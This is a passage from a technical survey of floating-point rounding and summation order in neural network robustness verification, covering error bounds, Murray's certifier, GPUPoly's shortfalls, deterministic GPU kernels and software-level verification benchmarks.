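Even in Order 2, the widened interval doesn't cover every result. On a machine that rounds up, adding 1/256 to ω gives ω + 2. If the machine starts with ω, each of the 512 small terms raises the total by 2, so the final result is 1024 instead of 2. Both widened intervals end below 10. GPUPoly's claim covers all rounding modes as well as all orders, so this sum contradicts it too.

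### Why one unit per term is too little

Let T be the sum of the absolute values of all the terms. Moving a term to the next floating-point number changes it by at most 2u times its absolute value, so GPUPoly's extra step adds at most about 2uT in each direction over the whole sum, regardless of the number of terms.

The error from an unfavourable order can grow with the number of terms as well as with T. Each addition can lose up to u times the running total, which may be large from the start. In the sum of 514 terms, T is about 2ω, so 2uT is about 4. But if a machine starts with ω, its running total stays near ω for the next 512 additions. Each of these can lose uω, which is 1, so the total loss can reach 512.

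GPUPoly also rounds its own additions outward, which widens the interval further only where additions in its order are inexact. If the analysis starts with ω, GPUPoly's rule bounds the same sum by [−3, 1027], which contains the 0.

Miné's formula includes an error term for every addition, but the size of each term depends on which numbers are added at that step in the written order. With the ones first, only two additions involve ω. If the expression starts with ω instead, each of the 512 additions of a 1 contributes about 2 to the error, and the interval becomes about [−516, 1540]. As with plain intervals, the tighter bound misses the result. A widening that holds for every order must account for the number of terms in the sum.

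A variant of GPUPoly that Murray built for a comparison has a more basic gap. It calculates in float64 but uses the float32 unit roundoff to widen the products, so its outward rounding no longer covers the network's float32 additions. For the sum of 514 terms with the float32 value of ω, it gives about [510, 514] even if it starts with ω, as the network does, but the network returns 0. Murray points out that the variant allows too little for rounding error in additions, and uses it because the smaller allowance favours GPUPoly in the comparison.

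### How much the shortfall matters

These counterexamples need terms of very different sizes that almost cancel. For ordinary networks in float64, the evidence supports GPUPoly's developers in practice, though not in theory. Murray ran GPUPoly's float64 analysis on the full test sets of five image classifiers with its original rounding allowance of one unit per product, with an allowance based on the standard error bound for rounding to nearest, and with no allowance. All three versions gave the same verdict on every image because the rounding allowance was so small compared with the margins.

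That experiment doesn't test an allowance large enough for every order, but a rough calculation suggests that such an allowance would also be small. Suppose a neuron adds 1,000 products whose absolute values total 100. If each addition introduces an error of the unit roundoff u times that total, the errors add up to about 10^-11 in float64. Later layers can amplify this error, but they would have to multiply it by about 10^8 for it to reach a margin of even 0.001. There is no known case in which the shortfall changed a float64 verdict for a normally trained network.

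In float32, the same calculation gives an error of about 0.006 for a single neuron, which is no longer negligible. Rounding allowances already determine many verification results in that format, since GPUPoly's float32 analysis proves almost nothing on four of Murray's five classifiers. If the weights are untrusted, the error can matter in any format, because a supplier can include enough ones alongside ω and −ω to make it exceed the widening.

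## How wide must a bound be to hold for every order?

A classical result of numerical analysis gives a widening that holds for every order of additions, which GPUPoly's does not. This widening depends only on the number of terms n, the unit roundoff u of the network's floating-point format, and the sum M of the terms' absolute values.

### The error of a sum

Each addition multiplies the exact result by a factor 1 + δ, with δ between −u and u. No term passes through more than n − 1 additions, whatever the tree, so the computed sum is the exact sum with each term multiplied by at most n − 1 such factors. Their product differs from 1 by at most (1 + u)^(n−1) − 1, and the error of the sum is therefore at most

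((1 + u)^(n−1) − 1)M.

Rump, in *Error bounds for computer arithmetics*, calls this the classical Wilkinson-type bound. Textbooks often replace the power with (n − 1)u/(1 − (n − 1)u), which is valid only while (n − 1)u is below 1. Rump (2011), in *Error estimation of floating-point summation and dot product*, removed this restriction for addition from left to right. Jeannerod and Rump (2013), in *Improved error bounds for inner products in floating-point arithmetic*, then proved the simplest version for every order and every n, provided that the machine rounds to nearest and nothing overflows:

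|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ (n − 1)uM.

The proof is by induction on the number of terms. The last addition joins two partial sums with n₁ and n₂ terms, whose absolute values total M₁ and M₂. Suppose the bound holds for both, so their errors are at most (n₁ − 1)uM₁ and (n₂ − 1)uM₂. We then need to show only that the last addition contributes at most u(n₂M₁ + n₁M₂), because the three errors then add up to at most (n − 1)u(M₁ + M₂).

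If M₂ is at most uM₁, the last addition may absorb the second partial sum. The first computed partial sum is a floating-point number, so rounding to nearest gives an error no larger than returning that number would. The error is therefore at most the absolute value of the second computed partial sum, which is at most M₂ + (n₂ − 1)uM₂, and so at most n₂uM₁. The same argument works with the two partial sums swapped.

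In the remaining case, uM₁ is less than M₂ and uM₂ is less than M₁. The error in the last addition is at most u times the combined size of the computed partial sums, and that size is at most M₁ + (n₁ − 1)uM₁ + M₂ + (n₂ − 1)uM₂. Replacing uM₁ with M₂ and uM₂ with M₁ gives the upper bound n₂M₁ + n₁M₂, as required.

Some sums come very close to the limit. If a machine starts with 1 and adds u again and again, it loses every u, and after n − 1 additions the error is exactly (n − 1)u. Here M is 1 + (n − 1)u, so the error is M times

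(n − 1)u/(1 + (n − 1)u).

Lange and Rump, in *Sharp estimates for perturbation errors in summations*, prove that no order gives a larger error than this when n is at most about 1/(2u), or 8 million in float32. A bound that depends only on n, u and M therefore can't be much narrower than the classical one.

The bound can be narrower if the tree's height is known. The height h is the largest number of additions that any term passes through. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Error Bounds for Floating Point Summation Algorithms* (2021) gives a height of n − 1 for addition from left to right and about log₂ n for addition in pairs. Lange and Rump prove an error bound of huM for every tree whose height is below about the square root of 1/u, which is 4,096 in float32. For 1,024 terms, addition in pairs reduces the factor from 1,023u to 10u. To use this bound, a verifier needs the tree's height but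 not the position of each number in it.

With directed rounding, the bound uses 2u instead of u, and n must again stay below about 1/(2u). On a machine that rounds up, the earlier sum of 512 terms of 1/256, plus ω and −ω, came to 1,024 instead of 2. The bound allows an error of about 2,052, so it covers this result, which both GPUPoly's rule and Miné's formula missed.

### From a sum to a neuron

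A neuron also rounds its products. M now stands for the sum of the absolute values of the n products. Jeannerod and Rump prove that the error of the dot product is at most nuM for any order of additions. Treating the bias b as one more product, b times 1, gives a bound of (n + 1)uM, with |b| included in M. This bound holds even if a compiler moves the bias to the start of the sum.

The classical bound with (1 + u)^n − 1 also holds with fused multiply-adds, because they remove a rounding and each product still passes through at most n roundings. Jeannerod and Rump note that their result covers matrix products computed in blocks, but not methods such as Strassen's that rearrange the multiplications. Winograd convolution also rearranges them, so the bound does not cover it. In the earlier example with three decimal digits, the original sum was 1 and u is 0.005, so the bound gives 1 ± 0.015,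 but the Winograd formula returned 0.

The bound needs a separate allowance for underflow because products can be inexact in the underflow range, although additions are always exact there. Jeannerod and Rump give an example in which every product is so small that it rounds to zero, so the computed dot product is 0 and the error is as large as M. Murray therefore adds about n times half the smallest positive number in the format, which is about 5 × 10^-43 for 784 products in float32.

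Some software replaces every result in the underflow range with zero. Murray found that TensorFlow does this in float32 and float64 and offers no supported way to turn it off. Additions then need an allowance too. Each operation can lose up to 2^-126 in float32, which is still far too little to affect a verdict.

### A rule for a whole layer

The error bound turns interval bound propagation into a method that holds for every order. For each neuron with n inputs, the verifier takes four steps:

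1. Compute an interval [L, U] for the exact weighted sum plus bias, rounding outward.
2. Multiply the absolute value of each weight by the largest absolute value that its input can take, add up these products and |b|, and round up. The result is M.
3. Compute E = (n + 1)uM plus the underflow allowance, and round up.
4. Widen the interval to [L − E, U + E], rounding outward, apply ReLU, and pass the result to the next layer.

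Like Miné's analyser, the verifier can add its own terms in any order. Rump (2015) derives simple error bounds of this kind that a program can compute in floating point.

Induction over the layers shows that every value the deployed network computes lies in its interval for every permitted input, even if every neuron uses a different order and the orders change between runs. This holds for the inputs because the network uses them unchanged. If it holds for one layer, the values computed there lie in the intervals that the verifier passed on, so their exact weighted sum lies in [L, U] by the inclusion property. The products' absolute values and |b| add up to at most M, so the machine's result differs from that exact sum by at most E. The result therefore lies in [L − E, U + E], and applying ReLU to both the result and the interval preserves this.

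The induction works only because the verifier widens each interval before passing it to the next layer, which takes the rounded outputs as input, not the exact ones. Widening removes no values, so the interval still contains the exact outputs too.

Methods such as DeepPoly can use the same term, E. If we add E to a neuron's upper linear bound and subtract it from the lower one, both bounds hold for the computed values, and backsubstitution is ordinary algebra on these inequalities.

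### What the rule gives in numbers

The sum of 512 ones, ω and −ω has 514 terms, and M is 2ω + 512. Since uω is 1, the error bound is 513 × 2 = 1026, plus a negligible remainder. The interval 512 ± 1026, or [−514, 1538], contains the result of every order, including the 0 and the 682 found earlier.

The bound needs far less widening for an ordinary neuron. Suppose a neuron reads the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, each between 0 and 1, through weights of 0.05 or −0.05, and has no bias. M is at most 784 × 0.05 = 39.2. In float32, the error is at most 784 × 2^-24 × 39.2, or about 0.0018. In float16, the same calculation gives about 15, which is too large to be useful for a neuron whose exact output cannot exceed 39.2.

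The next table adds two cases in which the verifier can use the height of the tree. With eight running totals, each product passes through at most 100 additions, 97 within its own total and 3 when the machine combines the totals in pairs.

| Format | Any order | Eight running totals | Addition in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | 3.4 × 10^-12 | 4.4 × 10^-13 | 4.8 × 10^-14 |
| float32 | 0.0018 | 0.00024 | 0.000026 |
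| float16 | 15 | 2.0 | 0.21 |

In bfloat16, the any-order bound is about 120, three times the largest possible output. These figures are for a machine that also keeps its running totals in the 16-bit format. Many accelerators add float16 products in float32, which would bring the summation error back to about 0.002, apart from a final rounding to float16. Murray lists this kind of hardware as future work.

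### Rounding as a change of weights

Equivalently, the dot product computed in floating point, in any order, is the exact dot product of the same inputs with modified weights. Jeannerod and Rump show that each weight needs to change by a fraction of at most nu. For the neuron with 784 inputs, that is 0.005% in float32 and 38% in float16.

In *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*, Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025) extend this view to whole networks, including rounding in the activation functions. They prove that the computed output is the exact output of a network in which every layer has slightly altered weights. The alterations depend on the input, so a verifier has to let every weight vary within a range rather than check one altered network. Miné's formulas use interval coefficients in much the same way, but here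 the ranges grow with n.

Beuzeville and colleagues also derive smaller, probabilistic bounds. If rounding errors behave like random numbers that average zero, many of them cancel, and the factor nu shrinks to about λ√n u. The choice of λ sets the confidence level, and for a single dot product the bound fails with probability at most 2exp(−λ²/2). *Precision-aware Deterministic and Probabilistic Error Bounds for Floating Point Summation* (2022) proves a similar bound that uses the square root of the tree's height instead of √n.

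For a layer with 784 inputs and 128 neurons, λ = 7 gives a factor of 196u, a quarter of the worst case. The probability that the bound fails anywhere in the layer is then at most about one in 200,000, according to the formula of Beuzeville and colleagues. Their experiments use λ = 1, for which the formula gives no guarantee because 2exp(−1/2) is greater than 1.

A probabilistic bound is proven only if the rounding errors are random. Beuzeville and colleagues note that their main assumption holds for stochastic rounding, in which the machine rounds up or down at random so that the average error is zero. Ordinary rounding gives the same error whenever the machine adds the same two numbers. In the sum of 514 terms, a machine that starts with ω loses exactly 1 in each of 512 additions, so the errors accumulate without cancelling. With λ = 7, the probabilistic interval is about [195, 829], which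 misses the computed 0. Probabilistic bounds are useful for predicting a network's typical error, but a supplier who chooses the weights can make the assumption false.

### The exact range and a safe enclosure

The interval [−514, 1538] is much wider than the range of results found so far for that sum, 0 to 682. Jeannerod and Rump write that their factors usually greatly overestimate the true error. The float32 bound for a sum of 512 ones allows an error of 0.016, even though adding them in any order gives the exact result.

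Finding the exact smallest and largest results is a different and probably much harder problem. Szász and colleagues conjecture that finding the tree with the smallest or largest result is NP-hard. They point to the worst-case error problem mentioned earlier, which Kao and Wang proved NP-hard in 2000 for sums with both positive and negative terms.

Szász and colleagues conclude that guaranteed practical soundness probably has a "prohibitive computational complexity". That would follow if a verifier needed the exact range, as a complete verifier does when a property is barely true or barely false. An incomplete verifier needs only an interval that contains the range, and the layer rule gives one with a single extra pass over the weights. The verifier then returns "unknown" more often.

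The layer rule would also have caught all four kinds of altered network that defeated the tested verifiers. In each of the three order tests, its interval contains both the result that leaves the labels unchanged and the one that shifts them. In the precision test, if the verifier uses the u of the coarsest format in which the network may run, the interval is about 1 ± 4, which contains both 0 and 1.

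### Overflow can depend on the order

All these bounds assume that nothing overflows, but whether a sum overflows can depend on the order of additions. The largest finite number in float16 is 65,504. Evaluating 60,000 + 60,000 − 60,000 from left to right exceeds this limit in the first addition, so the result is infinity. Subtracting first gives 60,000. If the sum has a second −60,000, adding each 60,000 to a −60,000 first gives 0, while adding the positive and negative terms separately leads to infinity minus infinity, which the standard defines as "not a number".

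A verifier can rule out overflow for every order with one check. The magnitude of any partial sum is at most the sum of the absolute values of its terms plus the rounding error, so no partial sum can overflow if M(1 + u)^n, plus the underflow allowance, is below the largest number in the format. Murray uses such a check and also requires that no single product overflow. In the float16 example M is 180,000, so the check fails and the verifier must return "unknown". The verifier must exclude overflow in a layer before it uses the error bound for that layer.

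### Murray's certifier

Murray's paper gives counterexamples to certificates that assume exact arithmetic, and it also presents a certifier that accounts for rounding. The certifier measures vectors by their Euclidean length and certifies all inputs within distance ε of an image x.

The certifier doesn't calculate an interval for each neuron. It keeps two numbers per layer: r, which limits the length of the exact output vector, and D, which limits the distance between the exact and the computed output vectors. Let ‖W‖ be the largest factor by which a weight matrix W can lengthen a vector, and let |W| be the same matrix with absolute values. For a ReLU layer, the new values are

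r′ = ‖W‖r + ‖b‖,

D′ = (‖W‖ + κ‖|W|‖)D + κ‖|W|‖r + u‖b‖, plus the underflow allowance,

where κ is (1 + u)^(n+1) − 1, or about (n + 1)u. The recursion starts with r = ‖x‖ + ε and D = 0, since the network uses its input exactly. The first term of D′ is the old error after the layer has stretched it. The others are the new rounding errors, which grow with the size of the numbers that the layer handles.

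In the last layer, a similar formula turns r and D into a limit on the error of the margin between two classes. The certifier calculates it once for the image itself, E₀, and once for all inputs within ε, E₁. It issues a certificate if, for every competing class,

computed margin at x − Lε − E₀ − E₁ > 0,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the exact margin. The two error terms are necessary because L applies only in exact arithmetic. Rounding can shift an output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so no Lipschitz constant exists for the deployed network. The argument goes from the computed margin at x to the exact one, then to the exact margin at the altered input, and finally to the computed margin there.

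Murray checked the theory with Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The Rocq proof assumes that the machine adds the products one after another. Murray notes that the error bound used in the proof holds for every order, but extending the result to other orders relies on the published theorem, not the machine-checked proof. The certifier is about 2,000 lines of Python that Murray tested but did not formally verify.

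The bound can also be too narrow for networks with biases, because the term u‖b‖ assumes that the machine adds the bias last. If a fused kernel starts its running total at the bias, rounding can affect the bias up to n times, and the term would have to be about n times larger. Murray's three original image classifiers have no biases, so this doesn't affect their certificates.

### What the certificates cost

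Murray tested six float32 classifiers trained to keep their Lipschitz constants small. HIGGS is a particle physics dataset, and the two EMNIST datasets contain handwritten characters in 62 and 47 classes. The table shows the percentage of test inputs that the certifier proved robust.

| Classifier | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
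| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

The large loss on CIFAR-10 comes from its longer input vectors and smaller permitted change, not from the size of the network. The EMNIST classifier with 62 classes has the same hidden layers and loses only 1.16 percentage points. A CIFAR-10 colour photograph has 3,072 input values, and r starts at 29.2 on average, compared with 10.6 for EMNIST. The permitted change is 0.141 instead of 0.3. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector, while Lε grows with the permitted change. As a result, the average allowance for rounding is slightly larger than Lε on CIFAR-10 but only 8% of Lε on EMNIST.

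The loss also grows with layer width, as expected from the factor n. When Murray widened the hidden layers of the HIGGS classifier from 128 to 1,024 neurons, the loss rose from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points.

The last column shows how much Murray recovered by also running each network in float64. The distance between the float32 and float64 results at x, plus the tiny error bound for float64, gives a much smaller E₀. On CIFAR-10 this alone raises the rate from 18.90% to 30.14%. The float64 run also gives the actual lengths of the vectors in each layer, which allows smaller values of r and therefore a smaller E₁.

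With these measurements, the certificate still holds for other orders of additions. E₀ is used only to work out the exact margin at x, so the computed margin and the measured distance just need to come from the same run. E₁ still uses the worst-case bound, which covers later runs in other orders.

In float64, the certifier proves the same inputs robust when it accounts for rounding as when it assumes exact arithmetic, but in float16 it proves none. It does not attempt CIFAR-10 in float16, because the rounding bound requires n·u < 1 and the first layer has n·u = 3,072/2,048 = 1.5. It also certifies no inputs on Murray's altered classifiers with enormous biases.

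### A larger allowance that costs less

Murray compared the certifier with GPUPoly on the five image classifiers. The next table shows the percentage of images that each tool both classified correctly and proved robust. Murray's float32 column includes the measurements. For GPUPoly, the table gives float32 results for the released version and for the variant described earlier, which allows too little for rounding.

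| Classifier | Murray, exact | Murray, float32 | GPUPoly, exact | GPUPoly, variant | GPUPoly, float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

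GPUPoly's allowance for a single sum is too small to cover every order, yet GPUPoly loses far more proofs than Murray's method. This is because GPUPoly widens every product during backsubstitution, and these extra widths multiply through the layers. Murray's method adds one term per layer to a separate error bound. It is also faster, taking 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, compared with 92 to 547 for the GPUPoly variant on a graphics processor.

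The comparison isn't entirely even. GPUPoly had an easier task, because it had to prove robustness only for a box of alterations that fits inside Murray's ball, but the classifiers were trained for Lipschitz certification, which favours Murray. Neither difference explains why GPUPoly's own results fall so sharply once it includes rounding in float32.

### Other verifiers for rounded networks

Murray also lists FMIPVerify (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) among the verifiers that account for rounding in the deployed network. It uses the same kind of optimisation as MIPVerify, with intervals that cover the rounding errors. Its developers tested it on networks about a tenth the size of Murray's, using MNIST and Fashion MNIST images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels. Murray doesn't say whether FMIPVerify's bounds hold for every order of additions.

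In February 2026, Szász, a member of the group that built the order-dependent networks, announced an algorithm that handles the non-associativity of floating-point addition and two verifiers based on it, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic. Szász said that they are "uniquely capable" of bounding the group's altered networks and that a publication was in preparation. The announcement doesn't explain the algorithm or give certified rates for ordinary networks, so it can't be used to compare the width of the new bounds with that of the classical ones.

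## Is it enough to fix the order and verify the program that runs?

An any-order bound must allow for every summation tree, including trees that the machine never uses. The other remedy is to make the machine always use the same tree, identify that tree, and compute the intervals along it. An outward-rounded interval then contains the computed value, by the earlier induction proof.

The sum of ω, 512 ones and −ω shows how much fixing the order can narrow the bound. Suppose a float32 library always keeps eight running totals. The first receives ω and then 64 ones, so its interval is [ω, ω + 128]. The second receives 64 ones and then −ω, which gives exactly 64 − ω, and each of the other six is exactly 64. Adding the eight totals gives [448, 576], which contains both the exact sum, 512, and the library's result, 448. The any-order bound for the same sum, [−514, 1538], is about 16 times as wide.

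Szász and colleagues expect practically sound verifiers to need strong assumptions of this kind. DeepPoly and similar methods can also use a fixed order, but they still need Miné's error terms.

### What the verifier must know

Besides the summation tree, the verifier must account for the number format and rounding mode of every intermediate result, which multiplications the machine fuses with additions, which convolution method it uses, and how it handles results in the underflow range.

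All of this can change while the weights stay the same. A new batch size or library can change the order, as the altered networks showed. A graphics driver update can also change the result of an unmodified program, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), because some GPU programs ship without finished machine code and the driver produces it when the program loads.

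Intel's oneMKL library returns identical results from run to run only if the executable, the instruction set and the number of threads stay the same, and Intel warns that fixing the instruction set can more than halve the speed. PyTorch's deterministic mode guarantees repeatable results only within one release on one platform. A proof that assumes a particular order of additions holds only under similar conditions, which someone has to check after every update.

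A program can also add in the same order on every run without outsiders knowing that order. Nvidia doesn't fully document the arithmetic of its matrix library, cuBLAS. Tools such as FPRev can recover a summation tree from test inputs. Yang and colleagues went further and used profiling and numerical tests to describe how cuBLAS computes each matrix product, including where it splits a long dot product into pieces. They then built their own kernels from these descriptions. On three recent GPUs, these kernels matched cuBLAS bit for bit, except in cases affected by a bug they found in cuBLAS.

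The same team built a program that compares two compiled GPU kernels and declares them equivalent only if they must return the same bits. It was meant to speed up autotuners, but it could also allow a proof to be reused when the kernel changes. If the new kernel is equivalent to the old one, any bound on the old kernel's output also holds for the new kernel's output.

### What determinism costs

Most measurements of how much fixing the order slows computation come from language models. These models are far too large for the verifiers described so far, but they rely on the same basic operation, the matrix product. The usual goal is batch invariance, meaning that a request gets the same output bits whatever other requests share its batch.

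Thinking Machines Lab's replacement kernels achieve this by adding in the same order for every batch size. Willison (2025) notes that the accompanying code ran the model Qwen3-8B deterministically under vLLM, a program for serving language models. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a similar program, that builds on the lab's work.

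These kernels are slower than standard ones. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measured at most 194 trillion operations per second for the batch-invariant matrix product and 527 trillion for cuBLAS. The gap arises partly because the batch-invariant kernel cannot divide a dot product among several cores. Yang and colleagues cite a loss of only about 20% for the same approach, so the slowdown probably depends heavily on the matrices and the GPU. One request that requires determinism can also slow down all the others. In a test by Gond and colleagues, eleven requests together produced 931 tokens per second. When one of them required determinism, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and the rate fell to about 415.

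The system LLM-42 generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels and then recomputes them in a checking pass that always has the same shape. If a token differs, the system keeps the checking pass's version and discards everything after it. In the test with eleven requests, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens per second. A proof about such a system would need to cover only the passes with a fixed order, because they determine the output.

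Other systems fix the shape of every batch. Many kernels use the same order of additions for every row of a batch and change it only when the shape changes. *CoRun* (2026) calls such kernels position-invariant and pads batches to keep their shape constant. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the batch shape.

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Detent* that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the order of additions changes because the server chooses between them based on the batch. Detent analyses the code that makes this choice and fixes the few values through which the batch can influence it. For the model Llama-3.1-70B, fixing six values is enough.

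| Method | What it fixes | Reported cost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang, deterministic mode | One kernel per operation | 24–36% less throughput | Gond and colleagues |
| vLLM, batch-invariant mode | One kernel per operation | More than twice the latency | *BlockLock* |
| BlockLock | The shape of the batch | 5.4–6.9% more latency | *BlockLock* |
| Detent | The choice of kernel | 4–17% more latency per token | Xin and colleagues |

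The rows come from different models and workloads, so small differences between them mean little. Xin and colleagues also measured the two deterministic modes and found 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal latency. The largest slowdowns occurred on overloaded servers, where requests arrived faster than they could be answered. At loads each system could sustain, the deterministic modes still took at least twice as long as Detent in the two cases tested.

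A fixed order can still be fast. Adding in pairs allows as much parallelism as any other tree of additions. When Yang and colleagues made the GPU compiler Triton always add in pairs, 19 of 27 kernels ran within 10% of their usual speed or faster. They also report that the developers of DeepSeek-V4, a large language model, made its training deterministic from end to end by replacing cuBLAS with their own library, which matches or beats the usual method in most cases.

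By late 2026, repeatability on a given system added fairly little overhead, but the guarantee is narrow. Xin and colleagues state that Detent's outputs match only within one deployment, with the same model and fixed values. Matching outputs across different numbers of GPUs requires further kernels that keep one addition tree across all the GPUs. A verifier must also follow the particular order that the system has fixed, which batch invariance alone doesn't reveal.

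### Adders that take several numbers at once

The proof by induction assumes that raising an input never lowers the result. This assumption can fail in matrix units that align a group of numbers to the largest one and cut off the digits that don't fit. Mikaitis proves that it can fail in such a unit's adder with as few as four inputs.

The toy format with three binary digits shows this, because raising one input from 7 to 8 can lower the sum from 10 to 8. In 7 + 1 + 1 + 1, the largest number is 7, so the last digit that the adder keeps is worth 1 and nothing is lost. In 8 + 1 + 1 + 1, the largest number is 8, so the last digit is worth 2 and the adder drops all three 1s.

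Mikaitis observed the same effect on an Nvidia A100. Adding eight ones to 33,554,430 gave 33,554,436, but adding them to 33,554,432 gave 33,554,432.

A verifier can therefore no longer rely on the two ends of an interval. Suppose the first number in the toy example can be anything from 6 to 8. For 6, the total is 9, which the format cannot hold, so it becomes 8. For 8, the result is also 8. A verifier that ran the adder only at both ends would get the interval [8, 8], but for 7 the adder returns 10.

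Outward rounding doesn't solve the problem. Mikaitis simulated an adder with eight inputs, seven of them equal to 1, and computed each sum once rounding down and once rounding up:

| First number | Rounding down | Rounding up |
|---|---|---|
| 16,777,214 | 16,777,220 | 16,777,222 |
| 16,777,216 | 16,777,216 | 16,777,230 |

If the first number can lie anywhere between these two, interval arithmetic takes its lower bound from the first row and its upper bound from the second. The interval, [16,777,220, 16,777,230], does not contain 16,777,216, which the adder returns for the larger number when rounding to nearest. In a related example, Mikaitis subtracts the two sums. The true difference is 2, but the adder gives −4, so a program that then takes the square root of the result fails.

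A verifier can still bound the error of such an adder by calculating the most it can cut off. Each number loses less than one unit of the last digit kept, and this unit is largest when the largest input is at its maximum. Multiplying that largest unit by the number of inputs, and allowing for the final rounding, gives an error bound that holds even if the adder isn't monotone. The verifier must know the group size and the number of digits kept, which manufacturers rarely publish.

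*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) recovers these details with tests for the grouping, internal precision and rounding of Nvidia's tensor cores. Its simulator, running on an ordinary processor, reproduced products of 4096 × 4096 matrices bit for bit for three GPU generations and three number formats. The paper introduces the problem with a four-term dot product that comes out as 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100. Its tests find the same internal structure in both generations, so this difference may come from the software rather than the adder. Such a simulator computes the output for one input at a time, so it can confirm a model of the hardware but can't replace a bound for a whole region of inputs.

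Yang and colleagues instead assume that a tensor core computes the exact sum of each group and rounds once, and they report that all their measurements agree with this. The assumption conflicts with Xie and colleagues' finding that the H100 cuts off digits. A perfect match with cuBLAS doesn't show which account is right, because two kernels that use the same hardware instruction will match whatever happens inside it. The difference matters for verification because an exact sum rounded once is monotone.

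### Sums that cannot depend on the order

Exact summation avoids the problem by making the result independent of the order of additions. Every float64 number is a whole multiple of 2^-1074 and smaller than 2^1024 in absolute value. A register with 2,098 binary digits covers this range, so a program can add float64 numbers in it as if they were very long integers. The additions are exact, and the program rounds only once, at the end. The sum of ω, 512 ones and −ω is therefore 512 in any order.

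A dot product needs a longer register than a sum because multiplying two numbers doubles the range of exponents. The usual size for float64 is 4,288 bits. For products of float16 numbers, Mikaitis describes a design that needs only 80 bits.

Exact summation also simplifies verification. Because each sum is rounded only once, plain interval arithmetic in the same format is practically sound, whatever order the verifier uses. Tight bounds on the exact value would also be safe once the verifier has rounded them outward to the network's format.

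The Ozaki scheme achieves a similar effect on existing hardware. It splits each input into 8-bit integers, which a GPU's integer matrix units can multiply and add without error. According to Yang and colleagues, both methods take several times the normal work. Some hardware may already sum this way. Mikaitis predicts from public information that the GroqChip, an AI accelerator from 2021, adds up to 160 terms with a single rounding.

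### Integer and fixed-point networks

A network can also use integers throughout. In fixed-point arithmetic, every number is an integer multiple of one fixed unit, such as 1/256, so adding two numbers means adding two integers. Integer addition is associative, so the order of additions doesn't matter as long as no total leaves the permitted range and the machine doesn't round any partial sum.

Overflow is easy to rule out for typical layer sizes. The product of two 8-bit integers is at most 16,384 in absolute value, and a 32-bit total can hold the sum of 131,071 such products. If the total can overflow, the order can matter again. Some processors replace a total that is too large with the largest number available, which is 127 for 8-bit integers. With an 8-bit total on such a processor, (100 + 100) − 100 gives 127 − 100 = 27, while 100 + (100 − 100) gives 100.

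Rounding partial sums can also make the total depend on the order of additions. Suppose a machine rounds the result of each addition down to an even number. Then (1 + 1) + 2 gives 4, but 1 + (1 + 2) gives 2, because the inner sum of 3 is rounded to 2, and 1 + 2 = 3 is then rounded to 2 again. Rounding each product before the additions doesn't cause this problem, because every order then adds the same rounded numbers. Rounding only the finished total, as integer networks usually do between layers, doesn't cause it either. This last rounding is monotone, so a verifier can apply it to both ends of an interval.

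Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative that permits practically sound verification, citing work by Lohar and colleagues (2023) in which the rounding error from converting a network has a known limit. But the converted network differs from the original, so a proof about one does not automatically apply to the other. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) address this gap by seeking a guarantee that a quantised network, one converted to fewer digits, gives the same classifications as the floating-point original. If the original's classification depends on the order of additions, the guarantee must also specify that order.

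### Verifying the code itself

One can give the program itself to a software verifier instead of modeling it in a neural network verifier. Software verifiers check C code and already treat each floating-point operation as the processor performs it. If the network is written in plain C, the code specifies the order of additions.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tests this approach on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 verification tasks ranging from single activation functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each task is to decide whether a stated property always holds. For most tasks, the correct answer is known in advance, either by construction or from trying every possible float32 input.

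SoftSign, an activation function that divides x by 1 + |x|, never decreases in exact arithmetic. In float32, however, it gives 0.9375 for 15 and only about 0.93749994 for a slightly larger input, about 15.00000286. Bounding such a function by computing it only at the two ends of an interval is therefore unsafe, even on a processor that follows the IEEE standard exactly. ReLU doesn't have this problem.

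Eight software verifiers had 15 minutes and 15 gigabytes of memory for each task:

| Verifier | Correct | False alarms | False proofs | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

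On average, the tools answered 11% of the tasks correctly and 3% incorrectly. Nearly all the errors were false alarms, where the tool reported a violation that cannot happen. The ten false proofs, which are more serious, all came from PeSCo on networks that encode logical formulas.

Many of the false alarms involved functions such as the exponential, for which the C language does not specify exact rounding. Giving the verifiers the source code of a particular math library almost eliminated CBMC's and Pinaka's errors on these tasks, but most of the answers that PeSCo and CPAChecker gave with that library were wrong.

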